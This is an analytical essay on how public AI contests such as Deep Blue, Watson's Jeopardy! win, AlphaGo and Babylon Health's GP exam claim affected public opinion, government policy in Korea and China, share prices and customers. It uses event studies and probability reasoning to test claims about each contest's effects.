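The newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer's response to Deep Blue fits the first story well. *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* quotes him as writing that the machine had won its second game "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." Schaeffer and Plaat's technical explanation of that game was much less exciting.

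DeepMind's message of cooperation did not convince everyone. *Us vs. Them* (2017) describes interviews with 22 people about the match with Lee. They tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a person, and feared that it might threaten human existence. The sample is too small to show how common this fear was.

Attitudes could also change later. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* quotes Jianlun Qian, a Go teacher in Wuzhen, who had worried in 2016 that AI would be the end of the game. After AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2017, Qian was thinking about how to use AI in teaching. At that event, DeepMind also had AlphaGo play alongside leading professionals, which suited its message of cooperation. But Qian had had a year to get used to the idea, so it's hard to tell how much DeepMind's presentation influenced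 him.

*Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017) identified seven broad subjects in 525 articles that two Korean national dailies published between January 2016 and June 2017. The Go match was only one of them. Others included AI companies and the uses of AI. The articles raised questions about lost jobs, errors and misuse, and what schools should teach. Because the sample begins only two months before the match, it can't show how much of this discussion the match caused.

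### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won on AI research over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the money would support a new research centre near Seoul, and that President Park Geun-hye also announced a council to reform national research and development. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reports that six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, planned to invest about 3 billion won each. Their combined investment of about 18 billion won would be less than 2 per cent of the government's.

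Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes Park as saying that Korea was "ironically lucky", because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. This is the strongest evidence that any of these contests affected government policy, because the head of the government cited the match as a reason within days.

But the government probably didn't invent the whole programme because of the match. The announcement came only eight days after the first game, which is very little time to agree on a five-year budget and recruit six companies. GovInsider also describes the companies as already setting up the research centre. The match may have made the programme larger, brought it forward or simply given Park a popular way to present it. Budget drafts from before 9 March would help show which of these happened.

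The World Economic Forum had proposed the concept of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" just before the match, and *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* argues that AlphaGo had more influence in Korea because it was associated with this idea. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, write that the general public became familiar with both "artificial intelligence" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" after the match. In December 2016, the government published a longer-term plan whose title referred to the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

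Korea's rapid spending did not make it a leader in AI. The analysts cited by the South China Morning Post thought its innovators were far behind and would struggle to keep up with China and the United States. The match has still remained politically useful. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a partnership with the Korean government and linked it to the match's tenth anniversary.

### Did AlphaGo cause China's 2017 plan?

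In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Commentators often credit AlphaGo with prompting it. Asia Business Daily's *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT* makes the broader claim that the match with Lee led countries around the world to rush to obtain AI technology, but gives no evidence about any particular government's decision.

The timing makes the claim plausible. The plan came 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee and two months after it beat Ke Jie in China. Two months seems too short to prepare a national plan, so if either match prompted it, the match with Lee is more likely. That match certainly drew interest in China. Fortune (2016) carried a report on 31 March that a Chinese team planned to challenge AlphaGo, but the team's aim was to build a better Go program, which is very different from a national industrial policy.

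The American Go Association summarises an article from the national security blog Lawfare about alleged Chinese censorship of the match with Ke Jie. If the authorities did restrict coverage, public excitement about that match is less likely to have pushed the government into acting, though officials could still have watched the games and drawn their own conclusions.

AlphaGo may have influenced China's AI plan, but the evidence is much weaker than for South Korea, where the president publicly mentioned the match. The fact that the plan came after the match isn't enough to show influence, because China had other reasons to invest in AI, including its economic and military competition with the United States. Drafts of the plan or interviews with the people who wrote it could show whether AlphaGo changed anything.

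### Underestimating the machines

People can also underrate a machine, particularly before it wins. The Ringer (2018) reports that Kasparov firmly expected to beat Deep Blue in 1997 and refused to discuss losing, saying "I never lost in my life." Lynn reports that leading Go professionals, including Lee, expected an overwhelming human victory in 2016.

These predictions had some basis. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue the year before, and AlphaGo's only known games were against Fan Hui, a much weaker professional than Lee, in October 2015. But both machines had improved since those games. The British Go Association notes that AlphaGo played fairly calmly against Fan, but started an early fight and played much more aggressively against Lee. Human champions rarely become much stronger in five months, so experience with human opponents was a poor guide to how quickly a machine could improve.

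A conspicuous mistake can also make a machine look worse than it is. Rashid (2011), in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, reports that Twitter users mocked Watson for answering "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". The correct answer, Chicago, was second on its list of possible answers, and Watson still finished that game with $35,734, compared with $10,800 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings.

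Watson's confidence in "Toronto" was only about 30 per cent. If such estimates are accurate, answers with that much confidence should be wrong about seven times in ten. In the same game, Watson gave a correct answer with 32 per cent confidence, which attracted much less attention. The mockery had some basis, because a person would probably have used the category to rule out the Canadian Toronto. The mistake showed a real difference between Watson and human players, but it did not show how good Watson was overall or how quickly such systems would improve.

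It is unclear whether Watson's answer "Toronto" led many people to underrate AI. One tweet mocking the answer read "The machines don't know all. Yet", so even its writer seems to have expected progress. We have better evidence that some experts underrated AI. Project Debater's builders, for example, did not foresee in 2021 how soon language models would rival human debaters.

### A pass without a stage

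Jones and Bergen's Turing test results were much stronger than Eugene's, but there was no ceremony, famous venue or celebrity panel. In 2026 the university announced the result as a first, as Reading had done with Eugene's in 2014.

UC San Diego explained more about how the machine had won. It said near the top that GPT-4.5 had needed a persona prompt, and it reported the model's much lower score without one, along with ELIZA's score. Readers could therefore see some of the result's limits without looking up the paper.

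The newer announcement still contained errors. It counted ELIZA as a large language model, and said that the models without a persona had no "explicit instructions", although the researchers had told them to convince the judge that they were human. These mistakes are fairly small, and correcting them would not change the main result.

The two universities also drew different conclusions from a pass. Warwick called it a milestone in artificial intelligence, while Bergen said the test was increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". Jones told readers to be less confident that strangers online were human. No survey seems to have measured whether the public took this advice or changed its opinion of AI because of the result. Many people had already used chatbots by then, so they may have learned less from the result than they would have in 2014.

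The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) criticises scholars who deny that modern AI is intelligent at all, and uses AlphaGo as one example. The criticism is fair when scholars change their standard only because a machine has met it. Bergen's interpretation could look like an example of this, but Bergen had a specific reason: the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing more knowledge. Block had also argued in 1981 that a machine could pass without being intelligent, long before any program came close.

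## What investors and customers concluded

Investors and customers left better evidence of their conclusions than the general public did. That evidence includes IBM's share price before and after each of its contests, and whether the customers who bought its technology kept using it.

### How to tell whether a contest moved a share price

A share that rises after a contest might have risen anyway. The usual check, which economists call an event study, is to subtract what the share would probably have done without the event. In the simplest version, that is whatever the market did over the same days:

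abnormal return = share's return − market's return

A share that gains 3 per cent while the market gains 2 has an abnormal return of 1 percentage point. That doesn't show that the contest caused the extra gain, because other news may have come out on the same day. Every share also departs a little from the market on ordinary days, so an abnormal return means little unless it is large compared with that share's usual departures.

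Deep Blue's win suits this method well. The match ended on Sunday 11 May 1997, so investors could first react on the Monday.

### Did Deep Blue add billions to IBM's value?

EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* gives the common account that favourable publicity raised IBM's share price, "adding billions to the value of the company". The shares did rise $6 that Monday, from $167.50 to $173.50. The share prices in the table are from the Los Angeles Times' *Dow Sets Record; Dollar at 4-Month Low*, and the market's return is from StatMuse.

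| 12 May 1997 | Gain | Closing price | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard | $2.75 | $56.88 | 5.1% |
| IBM | $6.00 | $173.50 | 3.6% |
| Pfizer | $3.25 | $101.25 | 3.3% |
| General Electric | $1.63 | $59.88 | 2.8% |
| Coca-Cola | $1.13 | $66.50 | 1.7% |
| S&P 500 index | | | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | $1.38 | $118.13 | 1.2% |

IBM's abnormal return was therefore 2.0 points. But the dollar had fallen, which makes American companies' foreign earnings worth more, and investors were buying multinationals in general. Hewlett-Packard's shares rose more than IBM's, although it had no chess victory to explain the gain. The newspaper had picked out shares that did well, so these companies aren't typical, but they show that a large company could easily have had a day like IBM's for other reasons.

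IBM had about 491 million shares before its two-for-one split, so a rise of $6 a share comes to $2.9 billion. Its annual report gives an average of 983 million shares for 1997, but that figure counts them after the split, and using it with the pre-split price of $173.50 would double the answer. IBM would have gained $1.3 billion of the rise by moving with the market, which leaves $1.6 billion for the chess match and everything else particular to IBM.

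If IBM's daily return typically differed from the market's by about 1.5 percentage points, a gap of at least 2 points in either direction would occur on nearly one day in five. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of the weekend's news would then run from a loss of $0.8 billion to a gain of about $4 billion. The match was also tied on Friday, so investors may already have allowed for a possible win. If so, Monday's rise would understate the full effect. Deep Blue may have added billions to IBM's value, but the share price isn't enough to establish that it added any.

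IBM's share price over the rest of the match is no easier to interpret. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the shares rose by more than $4 after Deep Blue won game 2, and by more than $10 overall to a new record. The old record was $175.88, so the shares probably started at about $165, which makes a $4 rise 2.4 per cent. On the Monday after game 2, the Dow Jones average rose 2.0 per cent and an index of computer shares rose 2.8 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Dow Jumps 143 Points, Shatters Record High* attributes that day's buying partly to an expected tax cut and hopes that interest rates would not rise. By 12 May the Dow had gained 3.1 per cent in six trading days, and the same percentage gain on $165 is about $5, half of the $10 rise.

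The Wall Street Journal's *Big Blue returns from the deep as IBM shares revisit '87 record* (1997) presented the new high as the end of IBM's recovery from its "near-death experience" in the early 1990s. That recovery better explains the longer rise. In 1997, IBM's value grew by $23 billion, it bought back $7.1 billion of its own shares, and its services revenue grew 28 per cent after adjusting for exchange rates.

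EBSCO also says that sales of supercomputers boomed after the match. Deep Blue was a specially programmed RS/6000 SP, and IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, told shareholders that the company needed to do better with its servers, particularly the RS/6000 and one other line. Both statements could be true, since the RS/6000 line included much smaller machines, but Gerstner would probably have mentioned a boom in the wider line.

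### What IBM got for $5 million

IBM spent about $5 million staging the 1997 rematch, according to Shenoy in *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer*. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM estimated its free publicity at $250 million for the 1996 match and $500 million for the rematch. On those figures, IBM got $100 of publicity for each dollar it spent on the rematch.

These estimates probably overstate the benefit. Advertising is worth what it adds to a company's profits, and IBM would hardly have paid $500 million for advertisements about a chess computer. The $5 million cost of staging the match also leaves out years of development. Even so, the match was probably worth the money. IBM's profit was just under 8 per cent of its revenue in 1997, so about $64 million of extra sales, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, would have covered the staging cost.

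A benefit of that size is too small to see in a share price. If the match had been worth $100 million to IBM, 20 times its cost, the shares should have risen by about 0.12 per cent, or 20 cents. After the last game, someone left a note in the press room that read "Buy IBM Monday morning!" Anyone who did so gained mostly because shares in large American companies rose that day.

### IBM in February 2011

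*Jeopardy!* broadcast Watson's match over three evenings, which makes the effect on IBM's shares harder to isolate. Watson had a large lead after the second evening, so the final result was not much of a surprise. Any test has to cover at least the four trading days from Monday 14 to Thursday 17 February, and a longer period includes more unexplained price movements.

*What Watson's Win Means For IBM's Stock* (Cohan, 2011) gives IBM's share price just after the match as $163.40, which valued the company at $203 billion. One price can't show a return, but it can help estimate how large a return would have been needed to stand out from ordinary price movements. If IBM's daily return typically differed from the market's by only 1 percentage point, its four-day return would typically differ by about 2 points, because independent movements grow with the square root of time. An abnormal return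 would have to be about twice that, or 4 per cent, to stand out. In a flat market, the shares would have had to rise from about $157 to $163.40, adding $8 billion to IBM's value, for anyone to be reasonably confident that the show was responsible.

Watson cost about $40 million to build, so the project could have earned IBM many times that amount without noticeably changing the company's share price. Cohan judged the shares mostly on IBM's earnings and thought they were fairly priced.

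IBM's shares reacted much more clearly on 23 February 2026, when they fell 13.2 per cent after Anthropic said that its Claude Code tool could speed up the modernisation of programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers still use (Diaz, 2026, *IBM Stock Drops 13% in February After AI Modernization Claims*). The market fell about 1 per cent that day (ZeroHedge, *Jittery Futures Erase Gains Amid AI Doomsday Fears*), so IBM's abnormal return was about −12 percentage points. Ordinary variation can't explain a fall that large, though Anthropic's post may not account for all of it, because a widely read report about the dangers of AI had also unsettled investors. Investors were reacting to a threat to IBM's revenue, and neither the chess match nor the quiz show had obviously changed that revenue.

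### From the quiz show to the hospital

IBM had customers in mind from the start. It moved Watson from a research supercomputer to its mid-range Power 750 servers for the televised match because the show would be the "biggest infomercial" those machines could have, as Morgan (2011) put it in *Humans Fight, But Watson's Chips Beat Quiz Champs*. An IBM economist told Cohan that Watson could help banks find the best way to raise capital. Morgan wondered how doctors, lawyers and middle managers would receive Watson.

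In February 2013 IBM announced Watson's first commercial use, which was to help decide which lung cancer treatments an insurer should approve, according to the encyclopedia article *IBM Watson*. WMRA's *Watson, IBM's 'Jeopardy!' Champ, Gets Its Own Business Division* (2014) reports that IBM made Watson a separate business division in January 2014.

The best-known project began in 2012 at the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) explains that its system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer or leukaemia, then help doctors choose treatments and find suitable clinical trials. MD Anderson spent $62.1 million and never put the system into use, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*. Nobody had updated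 it for the hospital's new patient-record software, so it couldn't use current data.

An audit found that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules (The Cancer Letter, *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures*, 2017). This is evidence of poor management rather than poor medical advice. The failure doesn't prove that Watson's methods were unsuitable for medicine, because a better-run project might have connected the system to the new records and produced something useful.

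Watson's quiz win was genuine, but there were good reasons to doubt that it would carry over to hospitals, where the conditions that made it possible were largely missing. Morgan describes how Watson learned from more than 15,000 past clues with their correct responses, and searched reference works such as encyclopedias, in which somebody had already condensed the facts. Watson's researchers found that raw material such as novels or technical manuals would only have made its answers worse. A patient's file is much more like raw material than like an encyclopedia. The best treatment for a particular patient is also often uncertain, so a hospital can't supply thousands of cases with agreed answers as easily as a quiz show can.

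IBM sold Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022. *IBM Watson* puts the division's cost at $4 billion and the sale price at $1 billion. Much of the money had gone on buying other companies, so the difference doesn't measure how badly the quiz technology did. In February 2016 IBM announced it would buy Truven Health Analytics, its fourth large acquisition of a health-data business in a year.

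The same article attributes a 10 per cent fall in IBM's share value by 2023 to Watson. This claim has the same fault as the one about Deep Blue, but the fault is worse here because the claim covers 12 years instead of one day, and almost everything else about the company changed in that time.

### Project Debater and AlphaGo's successors

IBM never turned Project Debater into a debating product. In March 2020 it announced that it would add some of the system's methods to its Watson software for businesses, including ways to recognise idioms, summarise documents and group similar texts by topic. Project Debater had used these methods on stage, but they were useful whether or not it won a debate. Language models soon did the same tasks with one general method.

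Deep Blue relied on fast search and hand-tuned chess knowledge, methods that did not spread far. IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* reports that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, attributed the large gains in AI since 1997 mostly to machine learning.

AlphaGo's methods transferred much better to other problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's approach to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. In 2022 AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as a game, and found some that improved on the best known methods. AlphaProof applied a similar approach to mathematical proofs, and in 2024 it helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

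The program that beat Lee Sedol could not have done any of this. Its training method transferred, but to problems where a computer can check the result, as it can in Go, and cancer treatment isn't one of them. In 2016, someone predicting where AlphaGo's methods would work next could have learned more by asking which problems had results a computer could check than by looking at the 4–1 score.

### Babylon Health's exam

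IBM and DeepMind had research aims as well as commercial ones, but Babylon Health, a British company that sold medical consultations by phone and video, tested its chatbot on the service it was selling. On 27 June 2018, at a live-streamed event in London, it announced that the chatbot had scored 81 per cent on questions from the final exam for trainee general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72 per cent. Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, called the results "a landmark" (Medical Xpress, 2018) and "phenomenal" (Digital Health News, *Babylon Health says AI abilities 'on par with human doctors'*, 2018). According to Best Practice AI, the company was already setting up services in Canada and planned to enter the United States, the Middle East and China.

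Babylon tested the chatbot on its own version of the exam, assembled from publicly available questions, because the Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, doesn't publish the real ones, according to MobiHealthNews' *Babylon's AI passes mockup of UK's GP exam, goes head-to-head with doctors*. The pass mark is the minimum a trainee needs, not the average doctor's score. Beating it by nine points shows that the chatbot would have passed this version, but not that it was better than a doctor.

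Babylon compared its chatbot directly with seven doctors on 100 sets of symptoms devised by other people. The chatbot was right 80 per cent of the time and the doctors between 64 and 94 per cent, so at least one doctor was clearly better. With only 100 cases, the chatbot's true accuracy could lie between about 71 and 87 per cent. Its advice on how urgently a patient needed care was safe in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for the doctors, but that difference could be due to chance.

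Doctors objected within two days. The Royal College of Physicians hosted the event, as Medical Xpress and Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors* report. AI Business' *Doctors In Uproar As Babylon Claim AI Bot Outperforms GPs* (2018) mistakenly places it at the Royal College of General Practitioners, which would have made it look as if the examiners had approved the result. In the United States, Stanford Medicine 25's *AI to Complement* argued that such software should support doctors' diagnostic skills instead of competing with them.

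Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong made the most detailed objection in a letter to *The Lancet* that November. They pointed out that doctors had typed in the symptoms, but the product was meant for patients, who may describe their symptoms badly or leave some out. One doctor's poor results had also made the chatbot look better by comparison. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the chatbot would do better than doctors in realistic conditions, and that it might do much worse. These seem to be the right objections, because they concern whether the results would carry over to patients and whether the comparison with doctors was fair, and neither depends on a belief that computers can't practise medicine.

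Babylon raised $550 million in August 2019, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion, and collapsed in August 2023. The exam certainly caused the headlines and the doctors' replies. It may have helped with the fundraising 14 months later, but investors putting in that much would also have looked at the company's contracts and growth, and nobody has shown how much the exam mattered to them.

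Babylon collapsed after the event, but it had lost a great deal of money on American contracts under which it received a fixed sum for each patient and had to pay for that patient's care. An excellent chatbot might not have saved the company, so its bankruptcy, like its $4 billion valuation, is poor evidence of whether the exam result was right.

### Robot makers and their shares

The Chinese company Unitree, whose robots had performed acrobatics on the country's Spring Festival television gala, listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. Two days earlier, it had unveiled a robot that it said could run faster than Usain Bolt. Its shares closed at 845 yuan, 460 per cent above their initial price, according to ChinaTechNews' *Unitree, China robot maker, surges in stock market debut amid AI boom* (2026). Euronews credited the robots' performances in its headline, *China's viral dancing robots power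 Unitree's 600% stock market debut* (2026).

An event study can't test this, because the shares had no market price the day before. The 460 per cent rise is measured from 150.8 yuan, the price at which the company sold the shares, so it shows how far that price fell short of what buyers would pay. The performances may well have increased demand, but a low initial price would produce a large jump even without them. China Money Network's *Unitree, Chinese Humanoid Robot Maker, Sees 629% Surge in Shanghai Debut* (2026) reports that shares in UBTech, another large Chinese maker, fell 10.6 per cent that day. Rival companies should have gained if investors had become more optimistic about all humanoid robots, though some investors may have sold UBTech shares to buy Unitree's.

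At the closing price, Unitree was worth about 200 times its 2025 revenue. *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by 15 October the shares had fallen to 404 yuan, more than 60 per cent below the first trade. People who bought at the initial offering price had still more than doubled their money, but those who bought on the first morning had lost most of theirs.

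Later movements in Unitree's share price show how easily someone could credit a contest with a rise. On Sunday 18 October, students competed in a national robot competition in Hangzhou, Unitree's home city, with at least one of them operating a Unitree robot by remote control. The shares rose 16 per cent the next day. The timing matches that of Deep Blue's win almost exactly, but the rise also followed a steep fall, and one analyst attributed the swings to short-term trading and changing expectations of the industry. Zhang (2026) reports in *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* that when the shares rose another 20 per cent on 23 November, other robot companies and the overall Chinese market were rising too.

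Unitree's performances are nevertheless more relevant to its business than chess was to IBM's. Analysts cited by China Money Network say customers use humanoid robots mainly for demonstrations, shows and research. A robot dancing on television is very good evidence for someone who wants a robot to dance at a shopping centre, but much weaker evidence for a factory owner. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, said that robot makers still had to achieve reliable performance and attractive returns in large industrial deployments.

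Companies without listed shares are harder still to assess, because they negotiate their valuations in private. OpenAI announced its perfect score in the ICPC programming contest in September 2025, and in early October its employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The contest result can't have been the reason for that price, because news of a planned sale at the same valuation had come out in August, before the contest.

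### Are contest wins useful signals?

Investors usually can't inspect a company's software, but a public contest gives them something to check. Losing in public is embarrassing, so a company with weak technology has a reason to stay away. Suppose half of all companies have good technology, and good technology wins a certain contest 80 per cent of the time while weak technology wins 20 per cent of the time. An investor who sees a company win should then put the chance that its technology is good at 80 per cent. Anyone who decided after AlphaGo's win that DeepMind's methods were worth backing was right.

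A win is much weaker evidence if a company can try in private and announce only its successes. With four attempts, the weak company gets at least one win 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) and the good one almost always does, so an announced win makes it only 63 per cent likely that the technology is good. Choosing the questions has a similar effect. Babylon chose its exam questions, ran the test and announced the result itself. IBM risked losing in public when it played Kasparov and the *Jeopardy!* champions, so its wins were stronger evidence.

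Even an honest contest result can mislead a buyer who needs the machine for a different task. Watson beat two champions under rules set by others, and MD Anderson still got nothing it could use. Before signing a large contract, a hospital can instead test the system on the records of its own past patients and have doctors judge the advice without knowing whether it came from the machine or a colleague.
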